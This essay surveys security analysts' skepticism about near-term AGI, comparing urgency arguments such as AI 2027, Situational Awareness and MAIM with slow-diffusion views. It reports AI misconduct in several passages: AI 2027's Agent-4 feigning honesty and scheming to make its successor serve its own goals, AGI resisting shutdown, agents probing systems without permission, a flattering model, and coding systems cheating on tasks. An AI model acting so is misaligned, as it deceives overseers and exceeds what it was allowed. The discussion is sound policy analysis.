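# Why Many Security Analysts Doubt That AGI Is Near or That AI Threatens Human Extinction

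## The claims in dispute and who disputes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some of the researchers and executives who build advanced AI expect such a system within a few years. Some also warn that it could give one country a lasting lead over all others, or escape human control and cause human extinction. Security analysts are the scholars, think-tank researchers, officials and former officials who work on war, intelligence, deterrence and great-power competition, and many of them doubt all or part of these claims.

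Security analysts have different reasons for doubt. Some expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armies. Others accept fast progress but deny that it would overturn nuclear deterrence, or think extinction would be very hard to bring about, or distrust companies that warn about the product they sell. Some fear that calls for caution help China. The label "AGI-skeptical" covers all of them, since it applies to anyone who doubts any one of three claims, namely that AGI is near, that its effect would be decisive, or that it risks causing human extinction. The equally broad label "AGI-concerned" applies to anyone who holds that AGI may come within years and could bring either catastrophe or a decisive shift of power, including both people who want to stop the race and people who want to win it.

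### Terms without an agreed test

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. AGI is supposed to lead to it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each advance helps produce the next. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this transition could happen before people recognize it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also carries the commentary on its site. Someone who believes in recursive self-improvement will expect superintelligence soon after AGI, while someone who doubts it can expect human-level AI fairly soon and remain calm.

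There is no agreed test for AGI. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND, a large American policy research organization, commissioned a set of papers on the race to build it. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), who edited the collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, left each contributor to define the term. They found that most of the definitions described a system that performs valuable or important tasks at or beyond human level, over a general range, and with a degree of autonomy. The definitions left open how many tasks and how much autonomy were required.

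The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, set a much higher bar for AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second requirement is close to superintelligence. A system that could do the work of a competent accountant, programmer and paralegal might well count as AGI for most of the contributors to the RAND collection, but it would not meet the USCC's definition.

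The lack of a shared definition of AGI causes problems on both sides of the argument. A person who says that AGI is three years away may have a modest system in mind but describe the consequences of an extreme one, using evidence about office work to support a conclusion about world power. A skeptic who insists on superiority at every task can go on denying AGI while systems well short of that standard break into computer networks. Nobody can score forecasts without common terms, either.

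Because "AGI" has several meanings, a government program to acquire it has no defined endpoint, and an intelligence service has no clear way to report that a rival has succeeded. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A government that feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike were technically impossible, and an ambiguous term makes that kind of mistake more likely.

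A recent US order has made the vocabulary more confusing. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which is the one US law already gives for AI. It covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, including a program that suggests films. John Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, written for the military news site Defense One, that the phrase was already a technical term. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Until Congress adopts a narrower definition, "Super Intelligence" in a US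 government document does not indicate how capable a system is, though the single word "superintelligence" keeps its technical sense.

### Four separate claims

Public argument about AGI tends to run together four claims:

- AGI will arrive within a few years.
- Whoever has it first will dominate everyone else.
- AI could end humanity.
- Government must act on this now.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The date of AGI depends on the pace of AI research. The claim about dominance depends on how states fight, hide their weapons and recover from defeat. The extinction claim requires an account of how everyone would die, including people in remote places. The call for government action also depends on costs and values, since it can be sensible to prepare for an event one thinks unlikely.

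The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, disputes the claim that AGI would bring military dominance, but not the claim that it is near. He writes that as a scholar of international security he is "not equipped to speak with confidence" about whether AGI is imminent, so he supposes that somebody builds it and asks how it would affect war. He concludes that the holder would gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than people expect.

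Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, forecasts in his paper for the RAND collection that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. He also expects it to greatly lower the barriers to cyberwarfare and to making biological weapons. But he rejects the policy that people most often attach to such an early date, which is that the United States must build this AI first no matter what, because he concludes that an unrestrained race leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

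Much of the security analysts' skepticism about extinction concerns the step from a catastrophe to the death of every human being. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that AGI would leave nuclear-armed states as vulnerable to one another as before, but he also sees a grave danger that individuals and small groups could gain the means to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A reader can accept this warning of mass death in full and want government to respond, but it takes a further argument to show that AI could kill everyone.

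Analysts' views on the other claims also do not determine their views on urgency. The CNAS commentator in The Dispatch holds that no one knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could survive it, but still wants policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, takes AGI seriously but suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one, a conclusion many people who fear AGI would reject. She places the main danger in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate. Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, bases her case for action on the industry's behavior. She argues that companies do not normally lobby for their own regulation or warn that their products could cause catastrophe, so when they do, the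 debate over whether government must act "should be over". Her inference works only if the warnings are sincere and well founded, and analysts who think alarm is good for business dispute that they are.

### Who the security analysts are

Security analysts work in university departments of political science, in policy centers such as Perry World House, in think tanks such as RAND and CNAS, and in government. They write for academic journals and for magazines and sites that officials read, such as *Foreign Affairs*, *Lawfare* and *Defense One*. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who co-edited the RAND collection, and Lauren Kahn have argued that AI will spread slowly and that the pursuit of AGI is therefore a poor guide for policy.

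Security analysts are trained to look for different things than AI researchers are. An AI researcher typically gives a model a set of tasks, records how many it completes, compares it with earlier models and extends the trend. A specialist in deterrence starts from an opponent who watches, adapts and retaliates. The basic concept is the secure second strike, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survive it. Analysts trained this way ask whether a new technology removes that ability, and are not much impressed by test scores. Military historians compare predictions with past wars. Weisiger, for instance, recalls the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan succeeded, but French and British generals could have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Even if a brilliant machine had chosen the best plan available, that plan could still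 have failed.

Intelligence analysts are expected to state separately how likely an event is and how good the evidence is. They express the likelihood, called an estimative probability, in words that correspond to ranges of numbers. Their analytic confidence describes the quality of the evidence, so they can judge an event likely even when the evidence is thin. People used to this practice will want to know the evidence for a predicted AGI date as well as the date itself.

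Security analysts' training in deterrence theory and the history of war teaches them little about how fast AI systems improve, as Weisiger concedes about his own field in a disclaimer. It also offers no past case of a weapon that could help design its successor. AI researchers may know a great deal about a model but very little about how an army buys equipment or how a government hides missiles. Confident claims by either group about the other's subject need support from outside the speaker's own expertise.

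The two communities overlap, however. The RAND collection included Brundage alongside scholars of nuclear strategy. RAND's program on the geopolitics of AGI is funded partly by gifts made or recommended by donors known for funding work on AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Anyone who discounts AI companies' warnings because of their financial interests should at least ask whether money has influenced security research too, whatever its conclusions.

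### How AGI entered Washington's debate

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. On November 19, 2024, the commissioners sent Congress a report with 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to have the secretary of defense assign AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation focuses on winning the race to AGI and does not mention loss of control or extinction.

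The USCC gives its reasoning in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report that draws on a February 2024 hearing. The commission argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its own favor. The chapter's key findings on AI cover chips, computing power, models and data. According to them, the United States leads in models and China has had mixed success. None of them concerns a Chinese program to build AGI. The call for a race therefore followed from a general belief about first movers, and the key findings provide no evidence that China had begun racing to build AGI.

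Congress took a broader view of AI in the same season. On December 17, 2024, a bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report on regulatory standards and legislation. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report as focused on the global race for leadership in AI innovation. During 2025 the argument over AGI grew in think tanks and magazines, where proposals ranged from a Manhattan Project to preemptive military action against anyone close to achieving AGI. Several bills in the 2025–26 Congress, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, dealt with a more tangible issue, the export of advanced chips. Lawmakers were still trying to attach the provisions of those two to the annual defense bill in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,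 2026). The commission's emphasis seems to have moved in the same direction. Its November 2026 AI proposals reported in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are security reviews for Chinese models in sensitive uses and a requirement that chip exporters show that sales to China do not crowd out American needs.

In 2026, alarm about AI itself became a central political issue. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that month's events. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about self-improving superintelligence. Companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered or probed outside computers without permission, including government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable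 models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Trump, who had dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", signed a voluntary accord with the companies, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Security analysts who had treated AGI as an academic topic now had to say which claims they rejected.

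The table sets out the main skeptical positions. One person may hold several of them.

| Skeptical position | What its holders deny | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly | That a powerful system would transform economies and governments soon after its invention | An early date for AGI, and very large effects over decades |
| Armies absorb technology slowly | That the country which builds AGI first can quickly turn it into military power | A lasting edge for whichever military reorganizes best |
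| AGI gives no decisive advantage (Weisiger; Fearon) | That its first holder could safely disarm or conquer a nuclear-armed rival | When AGI arrives, real but limited military gains, and mass-casualty weapons in more hands |
| Extinction is very hard to cause | That a dangerous AI system would be enough to kill everyone | Disasters with very many deaths |
| Industry profits from alarm | That companies' warnings count as disinterested evidence | Whether the warnings are true |
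| Safety advocacy helps China | That the United States should slow down or bind itself alone | Whether AGI is near, and whether it is dangerous |
| The forecasts lack adequate evidence | That anyone can name a date with high confidence | An early arrival, and the case for precautions |

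## The case for urgency, as security analysts make it

The skeptics are answering an argument with five steps. First, AI systems keep improving at about their recent pace until one can do the work of an AI researcher. Second, many copies of that system speed up AI research. Third, whoever is ahead turns a lead of a few months into a large lead in power. Fourth, rivals see this coming and either race harder or attack. Fifth, in the rush, people may lose control of the systems they are building. Former employees of AI companies wrote the best-known versions of this argument, but RAND researchers and former officials have also argued for urgency, and they do not all rely on every step.

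### From trend lines to superintelligence

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He estimates that the computing power that goes into leading models roughly triples each year and that better algorithms add a similar gain, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. He also counts gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent. He compares GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of that size by 2027.

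The second step requires automating only AI research, not the whole economy. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner points out that AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results entirely on computers, so AI could take over this work without mastering robotics or laboratory biology. He calculates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company now. He assumes that this roughly millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. Even then, a decade of progress in algorithms, a gain of five orders of magnitude, would take one year, and AI might pass from human level to superintelligence in less than a year.

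Aschenbrenner assumes that research would speed up far less than research effort grows because of bottlenecks, above all computing power. Researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more chips than people have. Aschenbrenner replies that they would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could save three to ten times the computing power on most projects. His estimate of a tenfold speedup relies heavily on informal judgments like this one. He also grants that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would cause a delay of a couple of years. The objection he found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning do not contribute more to progress at the leading companies.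 If the reason is that they lack chips, millions of artificial researchers might also contribute less than expected.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the same argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting contest, according to the scenario's website. The scenario uses a multiplier for how many times faster algorithms improve than they would without AI help. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 25 in August 2027. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast, but the multiplier rises only to 50 because computing power is the main limit here too.

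### From a lead of months to an attack

In the August 2027 chapter, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. That gap would ordinarily matter little, but it is growing, because each calendar month brings OpenBrain about 25 months of progress at the old pace and DeepCent only about 10. It grows even though China has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenseless against cyberattack. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers. In Beijing, some officials want to steal another model and others urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces most American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

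Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage because it would speed up research in every other field, including weapons. He compares superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years after Hiroshima and was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped there. He predicts the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he wants democracies to stay ahead.

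*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the most developed strategy paper on the urgent side, accepts his view of the stakes but opposes a government race for monopoly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome their nuclear forces as well. The paper argues that rivals would not wait for the leading state to finish the project, because they would have a reason to stop it whether or not that state could control its AI. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger, and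 if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Any government that tries to build superintelligence for its own dominance must expect others to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would start with espionage. They could then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Next, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, attack the data center physically, and threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a government could protect itself by building underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total spending would reach several hundred billion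 dollars, while spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue directly against the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the USCC recommended in 2024. They say that satellites would easily find the site, that many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait passively while the United States built a tool to dominate it. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They propose deterrence through MAIM, controls that keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and more chip manufacturing in the United States.

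They say MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but call it only "potentially stable". To keep it stable, governments would have to clarify which forms of sabotage to expect, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services. Deterrence also depends on rivals taking superintelligence seriously, since a government that doubted the technology's power would have little reason to risk a war over a data center.

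### Losing control, and why developers might risk it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies that hand decisions to AI may outcompete those that refuse, until switching the systems off would mean economic collapse or military defeat. Somebody could deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. Automated AI research could also advance faster than the measures meant to keep it safe, which the authors consider the likely outcome if anyone starts it at full speed with today's safeguards. They imagine one route to catastrophe in which an AI system hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. They say loss of control is the least understood of the threats they discuss.

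The authors fear that leaders would knowingly take the risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The authors think officials in a race for superintelligence might tolerate a risk above 10 percent if they believed the alternative was defeat.

*AI 2027* explains how a system could go wrong while passing its tests. Developers reward a model mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and they can check its honesty only in a few areas. Training therefore favors a model that appears honest. In the story, this produces Agent-4, which performs superbly and treats its rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain gives it the job of designing the next model, and Agent-4 plans to make that model serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

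Miles Brundage's paper, in the same RAND collection as the one by Kreps and colleagues, explains that a company would press on under such conditions because being first has benefits and careful work takes time. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 their reports typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods could explain part of this change. But if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more faults before release. As examples of faults that companies missed, he points to an OpenAI model that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it, and to coding systems that cheated on their tasks. He also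 cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against skilled state hackers.

Brundage's evidence comes from consumer products, where a mistake is usually easy to correct. He extends it to military systems by inference, and he accepts that slow procurement and caution may hold armed forces back. He expects competition to weaken that caution. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before any human understands what is happening. Another could be an attack by a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, independent checks that developers follow them, and incentives to take part. The checks could begin with advanced chips, because few companies make them and large data centers are hard to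 hide.

### How sure the authors are

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in their preface that "much of this is guesswork", though they add that it draws on extensive research and interviews. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, since each added detail makes the whole forecast less likely to come true. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so he thought events were about as likely to come later as sooner.

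Aschenbrenner says it remains to be seen whether the insiders who foresaw recent progress are right about the next few years. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called his essay useful but noted that much of it was speculation and projection. Two months after the essay's release, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) challenged its assumptions on the national security site *Lawfare*.

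A chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in three. However, some of the dangers could arise without all five steps. Two governments could go to war over a decisive weapon that neither was able to build, and a company could lose control of a system that gave its country no military advantage.

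### Five problems that do not depend on a date

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND make a case for urgency that requires no forecast of when AGI will arrive. They published it in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a Senate armed services subcommittee the next month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told the senators that the pace of progress was uncertain and "hotly debated". His argument was that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be so great that the government should plan for it. He asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, all as good as the best 1 percent of human ones. He and Predd list five problems:

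1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first holder a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes a country strong, for example by favoring forces that hide over forces that search, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's research for the view that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.
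3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making malware or a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but other advances are making the building easier as well.
4. Artificial entities. An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in world affairs, pursue aims that its designers did not intend, and resist attempts to turn it off.
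5. Instability. The race for AGI might start a war even if AGI never appeared, because governments would act on what they believed about their rivals' progress.

In a later talk, summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, a government that speeds up its own program because it fears a rival's wonder weapon gives the rival more reason to fear the same thing.

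Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable", so they do not want officials to wait for it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants rehearse decisions in a sudden AI-related crisis and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) also urges leaders to prepare, whether or not they are optimistic about AI's prospects. Many skeptics could accept this much, since planning and exercises cost little. The disagreement is over proposals to spend heavily, restrict an industry or threaten a rival because AGI might be near.

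### Wider support in 2026

The case gained ground in military and political circles during 2026. In February, Zweibelson (2026) predicted in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, that AI would exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and would immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought. This is a bolder claim about war than any in Mitre's testimony.

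Events in spring 2026 persuaded more people of the urgency than any essay had. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that was not yet public. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 4, 2026) reports that Mythos had led many newcomers in Washington, some of them powerful, to take advanced AI and its risks seriously. It adds that AI policy was being reset and that its new direction was still undecided.

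On the same day, the New York Times published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), by Dean Ball and a co-author from the other party. The two had guided AI policy under different presidents. They wrote that AI already posed "immediate risks to national security" and that the country had no strong plan to deal with them. They recalled that AI systems could barely write a coherent paragraph at the start of Joe Biden's presidency, but by 2026 scored above human experts on many tests. They expected AI to help researchers design still more powerful systems, a milder form of the second step in Aschenbrenner's argument. They warned that AI would overwhelm the government's capacity to manage it unless the country changed course, and they called for a strategy that both parties could support. Their agreement is evidence that concern had crossed party lines, though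 it does not establish how fast AI will improve.

By July, RAND (2026) was warning that damaging AI incidents might persist as companies and governments built autonomous agents into complex systems. AI's value to a country would then depend on how far its benefits exceeded the harm from accidents and misuse. The same paper treats the race to develop AGI as only one of five national contests, and lists separately the races to turn AI into military power and to adopt it across the economy.

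## The argument that AI will spread slowly

RAND listed the race to adopt AI separately from the race to build AGI, and the most developed skeptical position starts from the same distinction. Skeptics who hold it think a country gains much more power by using a technology widely than by inventing it first. They study diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, a government or an army after its invention. They expect AI to diffuse like electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies, which change many sectors but benefit each one only as it reorganizes around them.

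### Horowitz and Kahn's case

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made this argument to a policy audience in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the company's research to the Manhattan Project. Horowitz and Kahn thought GPT-5 looked more like an ordinary advance. They doubt that superintelligence is imminent, partly because of weaknesses they see in current models, but most of their argument would still hold if models kept improving quickly.

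They object to the idea of a race with a finish line, after which the winner locks out everyone else. They point out that AGI has no agreed definition and that AI is a broad family of technologies, so they expect progress in many areas at different speeds, over a generation rather than a few years.

Their main example is electricity. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electrical, Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s. Most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. Thousands of engineers and companies contributed, and none of them captured the world market or stopped the others from innovating. The combustion engine followed a similar course. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto invented the modern version in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that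 led because of how it organized production rather than because of its engines.

These examples support the point about ownership better than the point about timing. Franklin's 1752 experiment produced nothing anyone could buy, so counting from it makes the wait for electricity to spread look very long. Researchers built artificial neural networks in the 1950s, so if AI is counted the same way, much of its wait may already be over. As for ownership, Germany did not keep the car industry to itself, because foreigners could copy and improve on Otto's work. But people who expect recursive self-improvement think that AI, unlike an electric motor, could help design its successor, so a leader would pull away faster than anyone could copy it.

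Horowitz and Kahn also cite figures on failed projects. By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects deliver no results. In industry surveys, 88 percent of pilots, the small trials before full use, never reach production. The research firm Gartner expects companies to scrap 40 percent of their deployments of AI agents by 2027. Horowitz and Kahn blame many failures on poor integration with existing systems or a mismatch between the AI and the problem.

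These numbers are weaker evidence of slow adoption than they seem. A pilot can be a cheap experiment, and a company that runs eight pilots and keeps one has still adopted AI. The article gives no failure rate for ordinary software projects, so readers can't tell whether AI is unusually hard to install. Gartner's figure is a forecast, and if it comes true, 60 percent of the agent deployments will still be running.

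Their advice is for Washington to treat competition with China as a marathon. They want:

- training in AI for public employees of all kinds, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much;
- better government data systems and computing, with billions of dollars in procurement over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon;
- use of AI in routine work such as logistics, maintenance and acquisition paperwork, which would also show private firms that large bureaucracies can manage it;
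- more support for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers who lack the means of big companies.

Horowitz and Kahn do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they note that spending on chips and electricity would help both AGI development and the adoption of ordinary AI tools. Private companies pay for most of the work on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, so a federal agency that buys ordinary tools takes little away from that work. Horowitz and Kahn fear that the two goals will compete for public money and officials' attention, but this competition becomes serious only if the government pays for something like the Manhattan Project that the USCC proposed.

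### Ding's theory of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, supplied the historical theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review for the International Monetary Fund, Ding argues that long-run growth comes from adopting general-purpose technologies across many sectors, and that the countries that manage this become the leading powers. He disputes the "leading sectors" account, in which a country rises by being the first to dominate a few new industries.

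In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the celebrated new industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding traces the American rise to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through many kinds of factories. He gives much of the credit to ordinary mechanical engineers, because a country needs far more people to adapt a technology to particular mills and workshops than to advance it.

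In arguing for a race to AGI, the USCC assumed that key technologies reward the first mover, and Ding's history gives a reason to doubt that. This doesn't mean China will win. Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed to train the people AI requires and spread them through its economy, and that China is too attached to leading sectors. Horowitz and Kahn, working from similar premises, worry that China may already be ahead in adopting robots. Both judgments could be right, since Ding's is about the workforce and theirs is about machines already in use. Ding has few cases to draw on, because only a handful of countries have ever competed to lead an industrial revolution.

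### From a method to a changed institution

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to explain why diffusion takes so long in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They later published a guide to the essay that answers critics. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, and say that only in Silicon Valley would anyone call their view skeptical.

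The theory begins with three familiar phases, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use that tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early use by individuals and later changes to whole organizations, which makes four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure its progress and some limits on its speed.

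| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last steps to a dependable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
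| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Strong performance at one stage is poor evidence about the next. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A product must be reliable as well as capable. If a tool usually finds the right precedent but sometimes invents one, a lawyer still has to check everything. Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rearranged the building and the work around many small motors.

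Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. Companies get that kind of experience only when customers use their products. If he is right, a lack of practice, as well as a lack of chips, could make AI progress slower than the trends Aschenbrenner extrapolates.

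He expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, even if models keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that GPT-5's disappointing reception won them new readers, because their argument concerns what happens after a model exists. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them. The benchmark records that impress AI researchers therefore cannot refute this position, but fast changes in productivity and in how institutions work could.

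### What one fast step does to a slow process

A large improvement in AI may have a small effect if AI speeds up only part of a process. Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring a product through design, testing and approval, and AI can help with work that fills 30 of those days. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the 30 days shrink to 3 and the other 70 stay the same. The whole process now takes 73 days, which makes it only about 1.37 times as fast.

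In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, and the steps follow one another, then:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Better AI raises *s*, but with *p* at 0.3 the overall speedup can never exceed 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.43. Even an infinitely fast system would save the company three more days.

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If AI could speed up 90 of the 100 days' work tenfold, the process would take 19 days and run more than five times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will speed up the slow parts soon. They argue that earlier software already sped up much of what computers do well, and that what remains slow is often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. People who expect rapid change think AI will take over one step after another until few slow steps remain. Aschenbrenner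 applies the same logic inside an AI company when he allows for scarce computing power.

The formula describes how long one process takes. A firm that can draft plans almost for free might start many more projects at once or drop a step altogether, and its output could then grow by a factor of more than 1.37.

### AI Plus and the American frontier

China's AI Plus initiative is an official attempt to speed up the spread of AI. According to Horowitz and Kahn, it aims for widespread adoption, industry by industry, by 2027, and for AI to become part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. Abundanist's *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a newsletter article, gives the targets as 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets cover smart devices and AI agents, so they aren't comparable to the share of American firms that use AI. Officials under pressure to meet them may also count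 a barely used chatbot as adoption.

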